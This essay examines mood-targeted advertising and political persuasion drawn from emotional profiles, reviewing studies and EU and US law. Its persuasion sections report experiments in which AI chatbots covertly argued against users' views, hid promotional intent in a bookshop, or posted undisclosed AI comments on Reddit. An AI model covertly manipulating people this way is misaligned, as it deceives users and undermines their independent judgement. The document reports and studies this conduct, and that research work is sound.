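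The detector in the example is realistic. Its two error rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.65, which is between the AUCs Ahmed and colleagues achieved for people outside their training data and for people in it, although they were predicting regret.

An increase from 1.06% to 1.10% over 10 million adverts means 4,000 more sales. At a profit of $20 each, that is $80,000, or $8 per thousand adverts, which is more than many online adverts cost to show. But the example is generous, because it assumes that about one advert in a hundred leads to a purchase. The rate in the beauty experiment by Matz and colleagues was about 80 times lower. At that rate, the same relative improvement would bring 50 extra sales and $1,000 in profit, or about 10 cents per thousand adverts. The sensors and software needed to time adverts by mood might cost more than they earned.

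Few companies could tell which of these cases they were in. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.06% to 1.10%, an experiment would need about a million people in each group. In a 2015 paper, Randall Lewis and Justin Rao examined 25 large advertising experiments and found that most could not estimate the return to within a range of 100 percentage points. A big platform can run tests that large every week, but advertisers, regulators and researchers who want to know whether mood-based timing has any effect usually have to rely on what the platform tells them.

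### Who bears the harm

Timing ads to a person's mood can be harmless or even welcome. Someone browsing contentedly on a Saturday may be glad to see a holiday offer that they would rather not see during a bad day at work. The timing becomes a problem when distress is what makes a person receptive, because the advertiser counts the sale whether or not the buyer regrets it.

If the 4,000 extra sales are short-term loans, and one borrower in ten can't repay and loses $500, those 400 borrowers lose $200,000 in total while the lender gains its $80,000. An average would hide these losses, because the other 3,600 customers have no complaint and nearly everyone who saw the advert ignored it.

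The harm would also fall repeatedly on the same people. With the detector described above, someone receptive 10% of the time would see 6 well-timed adverts for every 100 moments, while someone receptive half the time would see 30. If low mood makes people receptive, the second person is probably the one who is struggling, and the system would show them more of these adverts without anyone having decided to target vulnerable people.

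Advertisers can lose too, because one that pays extra to reach people at receptive moments would reach them at ordinary moments two times out of three. These errors do not protect readers much, since a person the software wrongly classes as desperate still sees the loan advert.

The owner of a wellbeing feed who sold such timing to advertisers would have a conflict of interest. If anxiety is the receptive state, and the feed halves the time readers spend anxious, from 20% to 10%, the untargeted purchase rate drops from 1.06% to 1.03%. Advertisers would make 3,000 fewer sales for every 10 million adverts, and the owner would have to explain the loss to them.

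## How an emotional profile could serve political persuasion

A political campaign could use an emotional profile much as an advertiser would, but it would be harder to tell whether the profile had helped. A shop can see who bought a mattress, but votes are secret, so a campaign has to rely on surveys, experiments and, in some countries, public records of who voted.

No campaign is known to have used profiles built from readers' body signals. The closest reported case is from Mexico City. According to a 2015 article in The New York Times, a camera in a candidate's digital billboard there filmed passers-by, and software estimated their emotions from their faces. The campaign could use the results to revise the advert, but the results described a crowd rather than individual voters.

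### Changing attention, mood, opinions or turnout

An emotional profile could be used to choose which issues a reader sees while anxious or angry. Suppose the owner of a feed favours a party that promises to be tough on crime. The feed could show more burglary reports, and fewer stories about hospitals, at the hours when a reader is usually anxious. Even if every report is true and the reader's views on policy stay the same, thinking about burglary may lead them to give crime more weight when choosing a party. In 1982 Shanto Iyengar and colleagues showed that television news can have this effect. They edited a week of newscasts, and viewers who saw extra stories about weak national defences came to consider defence more important and judged President Carter more by his record on it.

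A campaign could also match a message's tone to the reader, sending a reassuring version to one person and an indignant version to another. Or it could try to discourage its opponents' supporters from voting, for instance by repeatedly showing those who already feel dispirited stories that make politics look hopeless.

Changing one of these things doesn't necessarily change the others. When Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostility on X, the effect on anger was gone by the day after the experiment, but people still felt slightly warmer towards the other party.

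Turnout is the easiest outcome to check, because American voting records are public. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues found that these users were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder. A platform could show such a reminder only to one party's supporters without knowing anything about their emotions.

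There is less evidence that adverts can discourage people from voting. In 2020 the progressive group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden, in an experiment with two million voters. Average turnout didn't change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, although the fall could easily be due to chance.

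### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that worked on American campaigns before it closed in 2018, made the best-known attempt to use psychological profiles in politics. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the firm had several thousand pieces of data on every American adult. It claimed to predict people's personalities from such data and to word adverts to match. Some of the data came from a Facebook quiz app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University. A few hundred thousand people installed the app, which also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people.

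Investigators established that the firm had misused personal data. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that it had deceived the app's users by telling them that the app would not collect their names. The UK's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly well-known techniques, and that some of the firm's staff had worried about exaggerated claims. The regulator found no significant involvement by the firm in the 2016 Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) write in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that the firm took part in the Vote Leave campaign, which is inconsistent with the regulator's finding.

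Nobody has shown that the firm's profiles changed an election result. Ted Cruz's campaign used them in the 2016 Republican primaries and stopped using the firm's data after South Carolina. The firm then worked for Trump, but its executives later said it had not used personality profiling in that campaign. No one randomly withheld the adverts from some voters, so researchers have no comparison group for estimating an effect.

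In 2020 Channel 4 News reported that a database from Trump's 2016 campaign put 3.5 million Black Americans in a group labelled "Deterrence". The campaign denied trying to stop people from voting. Black turnout fell in 2016, but it had been unusually high when Barack Obama was a candidate, so the fall is weak evidence that adverts kept people at home.

### Tailored messages and good general ones

Studies have since tested whether tailoring works, and their results appear to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement arises because they compare tailored messages with different alternatives.

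In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages. Some readers got a message tailored to facts about them, such as age, religion and party. Others got a message tailored to somebody unlike them, or the best message GPT-4 could write without any personal data. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with no message.

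| Issue | Tailored to the reader | General message | Tailored to the wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The tailored message about NATO was nearly six times as effective as the wrongly tailored one, but a third less effective than the general one. The first comparison alone would have made tailoring look very effective. On average, the tailored messages did not differ significantly from either alternative, and using more facts about the reader did not help.

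Simchon and colleagues asked people in the UK to rate the persuasiveness of political adverts from 1 to 5, and measured each person's openness to experience, a personality trait. With real Facebook adverts, each standard deviation of mismatch between person and advert lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points. With adverts that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit more or less open people, it lowered the rating by 0.03 points. Badly matched adverts therefore seem slightly less persuasive, but the results don't show that a matched advert is more persuasive than a good general one. The ratings also don't show whether the adverts changed participants' own opinions.

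*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports a similar comparison in which people said how much they would donate to a politician. When the message suited their ideology, a one-standard-deviation difference in how liberal they were was associated with donating about $2 more out of $100.

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues gave tailoring a more demanding test. They tried out a set of adverts on the public and used machine learning to work out which advert best persuaded each kind of person. They then compared tailoring with untargeted strategies, including showing everyone the advert that had done best overall. When all the adverts concerned the same policy, tailoring beat these strategies by an average of 70% or more, but mainly on one of the two policies tested. Its advantage was smaller when the software instead chose which policy to raise with each person,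 which suggests that campaigns may gain less from selecting issues for each reader.

David Rand, one of the researchers, nevertheless told MIT Sloan that they had not found much evidence that microtargeting works. He meant that targeting people by many personal details at once did no better than targeting them by just one. A campaign could therefore get most of the benefit from one detail, such as party membership.

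Tappin's team also knew from its tests which advert suited whom, whereas GPT-4 had to guess. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model's guesses may have been wrong or based on stereotypes, or that the best arguments for these policies may be the same for everyone. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they say that they did not conclude that personalisation is ineffective, and that later models or methods may do better.

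In the largest test so far, a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models hold political conversations with 76,977 people. Conversations personalised with data about the participant were only about 0.4 percentage points more persuasive on average than those without it. How the researchers trained and instructed the models mattered much more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for tailored messages over one general message.

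Campaigns can also improve their messages without profiling anyone. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. Theories about what makes an advert persuasive predicted the results poorly, so the tests were worth running. A campaign with voters' emotional profiles would still have to find out which messages work on anxious people.

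### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that a chatbot that could not see or hear its partner was more persuasive than skilled humans. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated their agreement again. AI moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject. This suggests that AI's persuasive power does not depend on sensing emotion, since skilled humans should otherwise have had an advantage.

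| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it gave more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. In most of the conversations with a human persuader, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

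In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the team surveyed many of the same people again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before an election or keep talking to them.

Other recent results show AI becoming more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots no more persuasive than a campaign video. By March 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported that newer models outperformed standard campaign adverts in experiments with 19,145 people. Choices between candidates may be harder to shift than views on a policy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American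 trials in which a six-minute conversation moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100.

Participants in all these experiments were paid for their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from voters but sometimes to persuade them. The lack of evidence is less reassuring about covert persuasion, because its sponsors would try to hide it.

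### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The longest test of covert political persuasion by AI produced a very small effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single conversation openly meant to persuade them.

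Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two answers. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through a political argument.

The gap doesn't show that secrecy itself weakens an argument, because the hidden arguments had to wait for users to raise the subject, while the open conversation was entirely about it. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. People told in advance that an AI will try to persuade them can still change their minds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that announced its aim reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 9.1 points, not detectably less than an AI that made no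 announcement did. The effect of the AI that announced its aim fell sharply only when the researchers stopped it from using facts and reasoned argument.

Other evidence shows that covert influence can work in some settings. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an online bookshop experiment in which a chatbot promoted certain books and hid its intent. Only 9.5% of people noticed its bias. This result may not carry over to politics, because most people feel less strongly about an unfamiliar e-book than about taxes.

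Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their views. According to the researchers' unpublished draft, these comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones did. Comments tailored to a user's inferred age, sex and politics did about as well as general ones.

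A covert feed could be more effective than the chatbot in the eight-week study because it chooses the subjects. It would not have to wait for a reader to mention the economy, and it could influence what a reader thinks about without arguing for anything. But it could also be less effective, because it can't answer objections and readers skip most of what it shows them. Velez and colleagues measured views on one policy, so their result doesn't show whether eight weeks of selected stories would change which issues people care about, or whether they vote.

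### A chatbot with heart-rate data

Unlike those two studies, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave the AI information about people's bodies, though on a small scale. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil width, and each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the chatbot received the measurements with an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

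Before participants learned about the sensors, they rated the chatbot with sensor data 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the one without it 2.33. Over all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 cases with the data and 12 of 46 without. After the disclosure, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear change in how far opinions moved. Since the disclosure always came at the halfway point, the order of the conversations could also explain the smaller gap.

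These effects are large, but the experiment doesn't show that the body signals caused them. The chatbot received the data together with the instruction to adapt, and the combination changed its style. It asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might have persuaded people regardless of their heart rate. A fairer test would give the chatbot the same instruction with someone else's heart rate. If opinions moved just as much, the effects would not depend on reading the person's own body signals.

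In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the chatbot had both the data and the instruction, in 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and in 2.8% when it had only the data. So the data affected what the chatbot wrote, but nobody checked whether the chatbot had identified the emotion correctly.

### Fear, anger and anxiety in politics

The idea of steering voters by their feelings has some basis in political psychology. According to the theory of affective intelligence, people follow their political habits when calm and reconsider them when anxious. In a study published in 2005, Ted Brader tested this with adverts for a 1998 primary election in Massachusetts, keeping the scripts similar but changing the music and pictures. Frightening adverts made viewers easier to persuade and less reliant on their existing preferences, while upbeat ones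 strengthened their loyalties and their interest in voting.

Survey evidence for the theory is weaker. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz argued in 2008 that people may feel anxious about a candidate because they already dislike that candidate. Anxiety also doesn't make people equally open to all information. Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson found that people made anxious about immigration paid more attention to threatening stories about it and were more likely to remember and agree with them.

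Anger often has the opposite effect to fear. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted 973 Americans to feel either angry or afraid. Fear raised their estimates of future risks, and anger lowered them. In a 2015 experiment by Brian Weeks, angry people were more likely to believe false claims that suited their own party, while anxious people sometimes relied less on their party and more on whatever information they saw. Nicholas Valentino and colleagues have also found that anger is more strongly linked than anxiety to taking part in politics.

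A campaign that made its opponents' supporters anxious might make them easier to persuade, but if it made them angry instead, it could strengthen their loyalty and make them more likely to vote. Body signals would be little help here, because they distinguish fear from anger poorly. If anger does increase turnout, a feed that calms its readers could unintentionally lower it, though no one has tested this.

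### How accurate the reading has to be

The fact that emotion affects votes does not mean that a campaign can control votes by reading emotion. An invented example shows how much depends on accuracy. Suppose half of a campaign's audience is anxious and half is angry. Message A moves anxious people by 4 points and angry people by 1. Message B moves angry people by 3 points and anxious people by 1. If everyone gets message A, the average shift is 2.5 points. The campaign could instead send each person the message that suits the emotion its software detects:

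| Emotions identified correctly | Average shift |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2.25 points |
| 60% | 2.50 points |
| 70% | 2.75 points |
| 100% | 3.50 points |

If the software is less than 60% accurate, the campaign would do better to ignore it and send everyone message A. At 70%, the gain is a quarter of a point, not counting the cost of collecting the data. The example also assumes that the campaign knows how each message affects each group, which it would have to learn from experiments.

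Even if the software identified the emotion correctly, the reader's mood would have to last long enough to affect a vote. A story that frightens someone on Tuesday evening may have little effect on their mood by the weekend.

### Small effects and close elections

Simchon and colleagues reply that small effects can matter because fractions of a percentage point often decide elections. In their simulation, adverts that perfectly matched people's personalities "persuaded" 2,490 more people per 100,000 than adverts with a typical mismatch. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of the advert crossed the middle of a five-point scale. A change from 2.9 to 3.1 would count, though that is much less than changing someone's vote.

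The argument is sound, however. Suppose five million people vote in a state and one candidate leads by half a percentage point, or 25,000 votes. Just over 12,500 people would have to switch sides to reverse the result. If a covert feed reached 1.5 million voters and changed the votes of 1% of them, 15,000 people would switch, which is enough. But if the feed changed only their view on a policy, and one in ten of those people also changed their vote, only 1,500 would switch. The 1-point shift that Velez and colleagues found was in views on a policy, so 1,500 is probably closer to the effect their result implies for an election.

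Political scientists pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Effects appeared when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters it could persuade. An emotional profile may be most useful to a campaign for finding those voters, rather than for choosing the tone of a message, but nobody has tested whether people who react strongly to news are easier to persuade.

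Rival campaigns usually cancel out some of each other's influence, but a campaign can't answer covert messages because it doesn't know about them. A feed's owner could also reach millions of people in the last days of a campaign, when there is little time for the effect to fade. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on adverts matched to personality and found that the matched adverts kept their persuasive advantage.

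A losing candidate would struggle to prove that a feed had changed the result. In the example above, a shift of 0.3% of the state's voters would be enough to reverse it, but a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is too large to detect such a shift. Only the feed's own records could show which readers saw which stories, and when.

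## What the law permits and forbids

No law in force on 5 December 2026 specifically covers wellbeing feeds, but several laws apply to parts of one, depending on what the software measures, what it infers and who pays. A hypothetical news app shows how these laws fit together. The app belongs to a European newspaper and carries only that paper's articles. A reader turns on a setting for calmer evenings and lets the app read their pulse from a watch. The app estimates the reader's mood and stores a profile. Later the newspaper uses the profile to sell adverts, first for mattresses and loans, then for a political party.

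| EU law | What it governs in the app | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Collecting the pulse, keeping the profile and reusing it | Applies since 2018 |
| AI Act: bans | Harmful manipulation, and inferring emotions at work or in education | Apply since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: duty to inform | Telling readers that emotion recognition is running | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
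| AI Act: high-risk duties | Testing, documenting and overseeing the mood software | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act | Adverts and feeds on online platforms | Applies in full since February 2024 |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Targeted political adverts | Applies since 10 October 2025 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Personalised adverts and addictive features | Proposal of 11 November 2026 |

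### Reading the pulse

The GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, defines special categories of data, which include data about health, political opinions and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. A company may not use such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and for a news app the only realistic one is the person's explicit consent.

In 2015 the EU's data protection authorities advised that raw sensor readings become health data when someone can use them, alone or with other data, to draw conclusions about a person's health. A single pulse reading of 70 beats a minute reveals little, but months of evening readings could point to a heart condition or a long spell of anxiety, so the newspaper would be rash not to treat them as health data.

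Consent has to be informed, freely given and specific to a purpose. A reader who turns on the switch for calmer evenings therefore lets the newspaper use their pulse to choose articles, but not for advertising. Withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does. Under the GDPR, data about the body are biometric only if they allow or confirm the identification of a person. The AI Act drops that condition, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, published in February 2025. A pulse reading that cannot be used to identify anyone can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

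### Inferring a mood

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This covers an app that infers from a user's pulse that they are frightened, but not one that only displays the pulse or that infers fear from data that isn't biometric.

| What the app uses | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? | Reason |
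|---|---|---|
| Pulse or eye movements | Yes | The Commission lists heartbeats and eye tracking as biometric |
| Typing rhythm | Yes | The Commission gives keystrokes as an example |
| Speed and pressure of swipes | Probably | They resemble keystrokes, but the Commission does not mention them |
| Articles opened and time spent on each | Probably not | They record choices more than bodily characteristics |
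| Words in a reader's comments | No | The Commission excludes emotion inferred from written text |
| Pulse, used only to detect tiredness | No | The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue |

These rules cover only biometric data, so they do not apply to ordinary text analysis, including software that labels an article as joyful or sad. Two apps could therefore reach the same conclusion about the same reader but face different duties, because one used data from a watch and the other used the reader's comments.

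Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education does not mention biometric data. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to biometric data for consistency with the rest of the Act, but they are not binding, and a court could decide that the ban also covers text.

The ban does not cover newspaper readers at home, because they are customers, not staff or pupils. The Commission explains the ban by the power that employers have over staff and schools have over pupils. In its example, a call centre may not use voice software to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its callers' anger. If an employer gave staff the app to cheer them up and it inferred their moods during work, the ban would probably apply, because the only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons.

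The AI Act allows emotion recognition outside work and education but imposes duties on its use. Since August, the newspaper has had to tell readers that such a system is running, no later than when they first encounter it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, gives a wearable that infers mood as an example. A notice when the reader first opens the calm setting would be enough. The European Commission (2026) confirms in those guidelines that the AI Act doesn't require the notice to explain why the system is running, but the GDPR separately requires the newspaper to state its purposes. Giving notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal use legal.

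All permitted emotion recognition systems are high-risk under the Act. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that draft guidelines from May 2026 include smartwatch software that detects feelings from heart rate in this category. Some systems on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt if they do only minor preparatory work, but Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, notes that this exception never applies to systems that profile people. The newspaper's app builds a profile of each reader, so it could not use the exception.

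Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and declare how accurate the system is. Declaring accuracy could embarrass this app's developer, because in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, a watch predicted regret barely better than chance for people it had no data on.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems on the list that includes emotion recognition, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Until then, the app's owner has to tell readers about the mood software but does not have to meet the Act's standards for testing it.

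### Keeping a profile

A stored profile may reveal much more than the readings that went into it. The leading ruling on sensitive information deduced from other data is case C-184/20, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 1 August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and an ethics commission would publish part of the declaration online. The published part could include the name of a spouse or partner. The court ruled that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data because anyone who saw it could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation, even though a name does not itself belong to any special category.

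The same reasoning could cover an emotional profile. A record of strong reactions to immigration stories might reveal a reader's politics, and a record of slow recovery from bad news might suggest depression. CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank, describes the current rule as covering data from which sensitive characteristics can be inferred with "a sufficient degree of likelihood". The court has not given a percentage. In the earlier immigration example, the guess at a reader's party was 60% certain after one story and 92% after ten. A judge could decide that the records reveal political opinions at 92% but not at 60%, but the newspaper would have no way of telling when the rule began to apply to its records.

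In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that the restrictions apply whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A feed that classed someone as depressed could therefore breach the law even if the classification was wrong.

A reasonable objection to reading the ruling this broadly is that companies would need explicit consent for nearly everything they record, because almost any data can support some guess about health or politics. The objection is weaker for an emotional profile than for a shopping list, because the newspaper records readers' reactions to infer their state of mind.

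The GDPR also restricts how a profile may be used after it is created. A company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one, and it has to delete what it no longer needs. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, that Meta could not use all its personal data for advertising without limits on time or type of data. A company that bought the newspaper would need its own legal basis for using the profiles. A reader's consent to recommendations for calmer evenings would not cover use by a data broker.

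Readers can ask the company for a copy of their profile or ask it to delete the profile. They can also object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Some of these rules may change. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows that governments were negotiating separate amendments to the GDPR in February.

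### Selling a product

Suppose the newspaper now lets advertisers pay to reach readers when they are easiest to persuade. The AI Act bans this only in some serious cases. Its first relevant ban covers techniques that people are not conscious of and techniques that are deliberately manipulative or deceptive. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company need not have intended to distort the person's decision.

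Someone who buys a decent mattress at a fair price has suffered no significant harm, even if the app cleverly timed the offer. An expensive loan could cause such harm. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the Commission's examples of banned practices include designs that manipulate people into substantial financial commitments. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* stresses that each case needs its own assessment, and the Act's preamble states that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

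The second ban applies to exploiting a person's vulnerabilities only if they are due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Temporary fear caused by the news does not qualify, but a reader's depression might count as a disability, and heavy debt as an economic situation. The app would be most likely to break this rule by offering loans to indebted readers when they were anxious, but even then the ban would apply only if the offers caused significant harm or were likely to.

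Consumer law applies more directly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders to put undue pressure on consumers. One factor is whether a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement. The Commission's 2021 guidance gives the example of a trader who discovers that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time emotional adverts, which is much like the allegation against Facebook. A stored profile would be good evidence that the trader knew about the circumstance.

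#### Rules that stop at platforms

The Digital Services Act bans adverts based on profiling that uses special categories of data. It also bans showing profiling-based adverts to anyone the service knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one feed that does not use profiling, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. These services must also assess and reduce risks to users' mental wellbeing.

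None of these provisions applies to the invented app, because they cover online platforms, which publish material that other people supply, and the app carries a newspaper's own articles. Adding readers' comments would probably not change this, because the Act's preamble gives a newspaper's comments section as an example of a minor feature that does not make its owner a platform. If TikTok or Facebook built the same feed, it would have to obey all of these provisions.

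The proposed Digital Fairness Act would narrow this difference. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reads Article 12 as extending the two advertising bans to other traders. The newspaper's advert would then be illegal if "anxious tonight" counts as health data because it reveals something about the reader's health. If it is only a passing feeling, Article 12 would not apply to an adult reader.

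In its 2025 consultation, the Commission raised the problem of adverts that exploit "negative mental states", according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The preferred option in its impact assessment also included a ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities in general. That ban would have been the rule most directly aimed at mood-based selling, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog did not find it in Article 12.

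Other parts of the proposal might fill some of the gap. Article 10 bans manipulative interfaces on any trader's site or app. Under the proposal, vulnerability can also result from personal circumstances, as well as from age or disability, and continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A regulator could therefore object to a feed that used a reader's anxiety to keep them scrolling, even if they bought nothing. But the circumstance must be grave enough to impair judgement, and an ordinary bad mood may not qualify.

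The proposal also addresses doomscrolling. It names autoplay and uninterrupted scrolling as features that can encourage compulsive use, but mostly requires companies to let people switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that this leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies have tested on them. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred such features to be off by default. The Commission rejected a general rule requiring this, partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

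Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so they could not bind the newspaper for at least a year, and probably longer.

### Running a political advert

Political advertisers face much stricter rules on targeting anxious readers than commercial advertisers do. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, anyone who uses personal data to target online political adverts must collect the data from the person concerned, obtain explicit consent specifically for political advertising, and avoid profiling with special categories of data, according to a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke. They also may not target anyone known to be more than a year below voting age.

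The reader's consent to calmer evenings does not meet the second condition. If the profile reveals health or political opinions, it also fails the third, even with the reader's consent. A party that bought old profiles from a bankrupt feed would fail the first. The law is less clear about a mood that the newspaper inferred from pulse data it collected itself. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, mentions inferred data among the material that political advertisers often use, so lawmakers knew of the practice.

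Google and Meta, two of the largest sellers of political adverts, have stopped offering them in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would withdraw before the regulation applied. Meta announced its own withdrawal in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable, and stopped taking political, electoral and social issue adverts that October. These withdrawals removed the most powerful tools for targeting voters, but also made it harder for small parties to reach people cheaply. Campaigns could still spend their money elsewhere, including on adverts in a newspaper's app.

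The regulation covers paid political messages and those that political actors produce themselves, but it covers a newspaper's editorial content only if a third party pays for it. The feed owner in the earlier example, who shows anxious readers more burglary reports to help a party that is tough on crime, would therefore break no rule on political advertising, as long as no third party had paid for this.

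The GDPR would still apply, because the newspaper would be using health data for a purpose the reader never agreed to, and a regulator could act on that. A regulator would have much more trouble acting against an owner who showed everyone the extra burglary reports, because that requires no personal data and editors have always been free to make such choices.

### The same app in the United States

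The United States has no general federal law on personal data. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, so it normally wouldn't apply to a news app. The main federal protection comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

Deception is easier to prove. If the newspaper promised to use pulse data only to choose articles and then gave it to advertisers, the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. In 2023 the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle charges that it had shared customers' mental health information with companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising, after promising to keep it private. The settlement banned it from sharing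 health data for advertising.

The FTC would find it harder to pursue an app that made no promises. To prove a practice unfair, the agency must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Selling sensitive data could meet this test, but making people briefly anxious probably would not, because the agency's policy since 1980 has been that emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

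Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers vital signs and also health information that software infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide a service the person has requested. It needs a separate signed authorisation to sell the data, which must name the buyer and expires after a year. Residents can sue under the act, but Nevada's similar law does not allow private lawsuits.

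Newer state laws on neural data offer less protection against this app than their name suggests:

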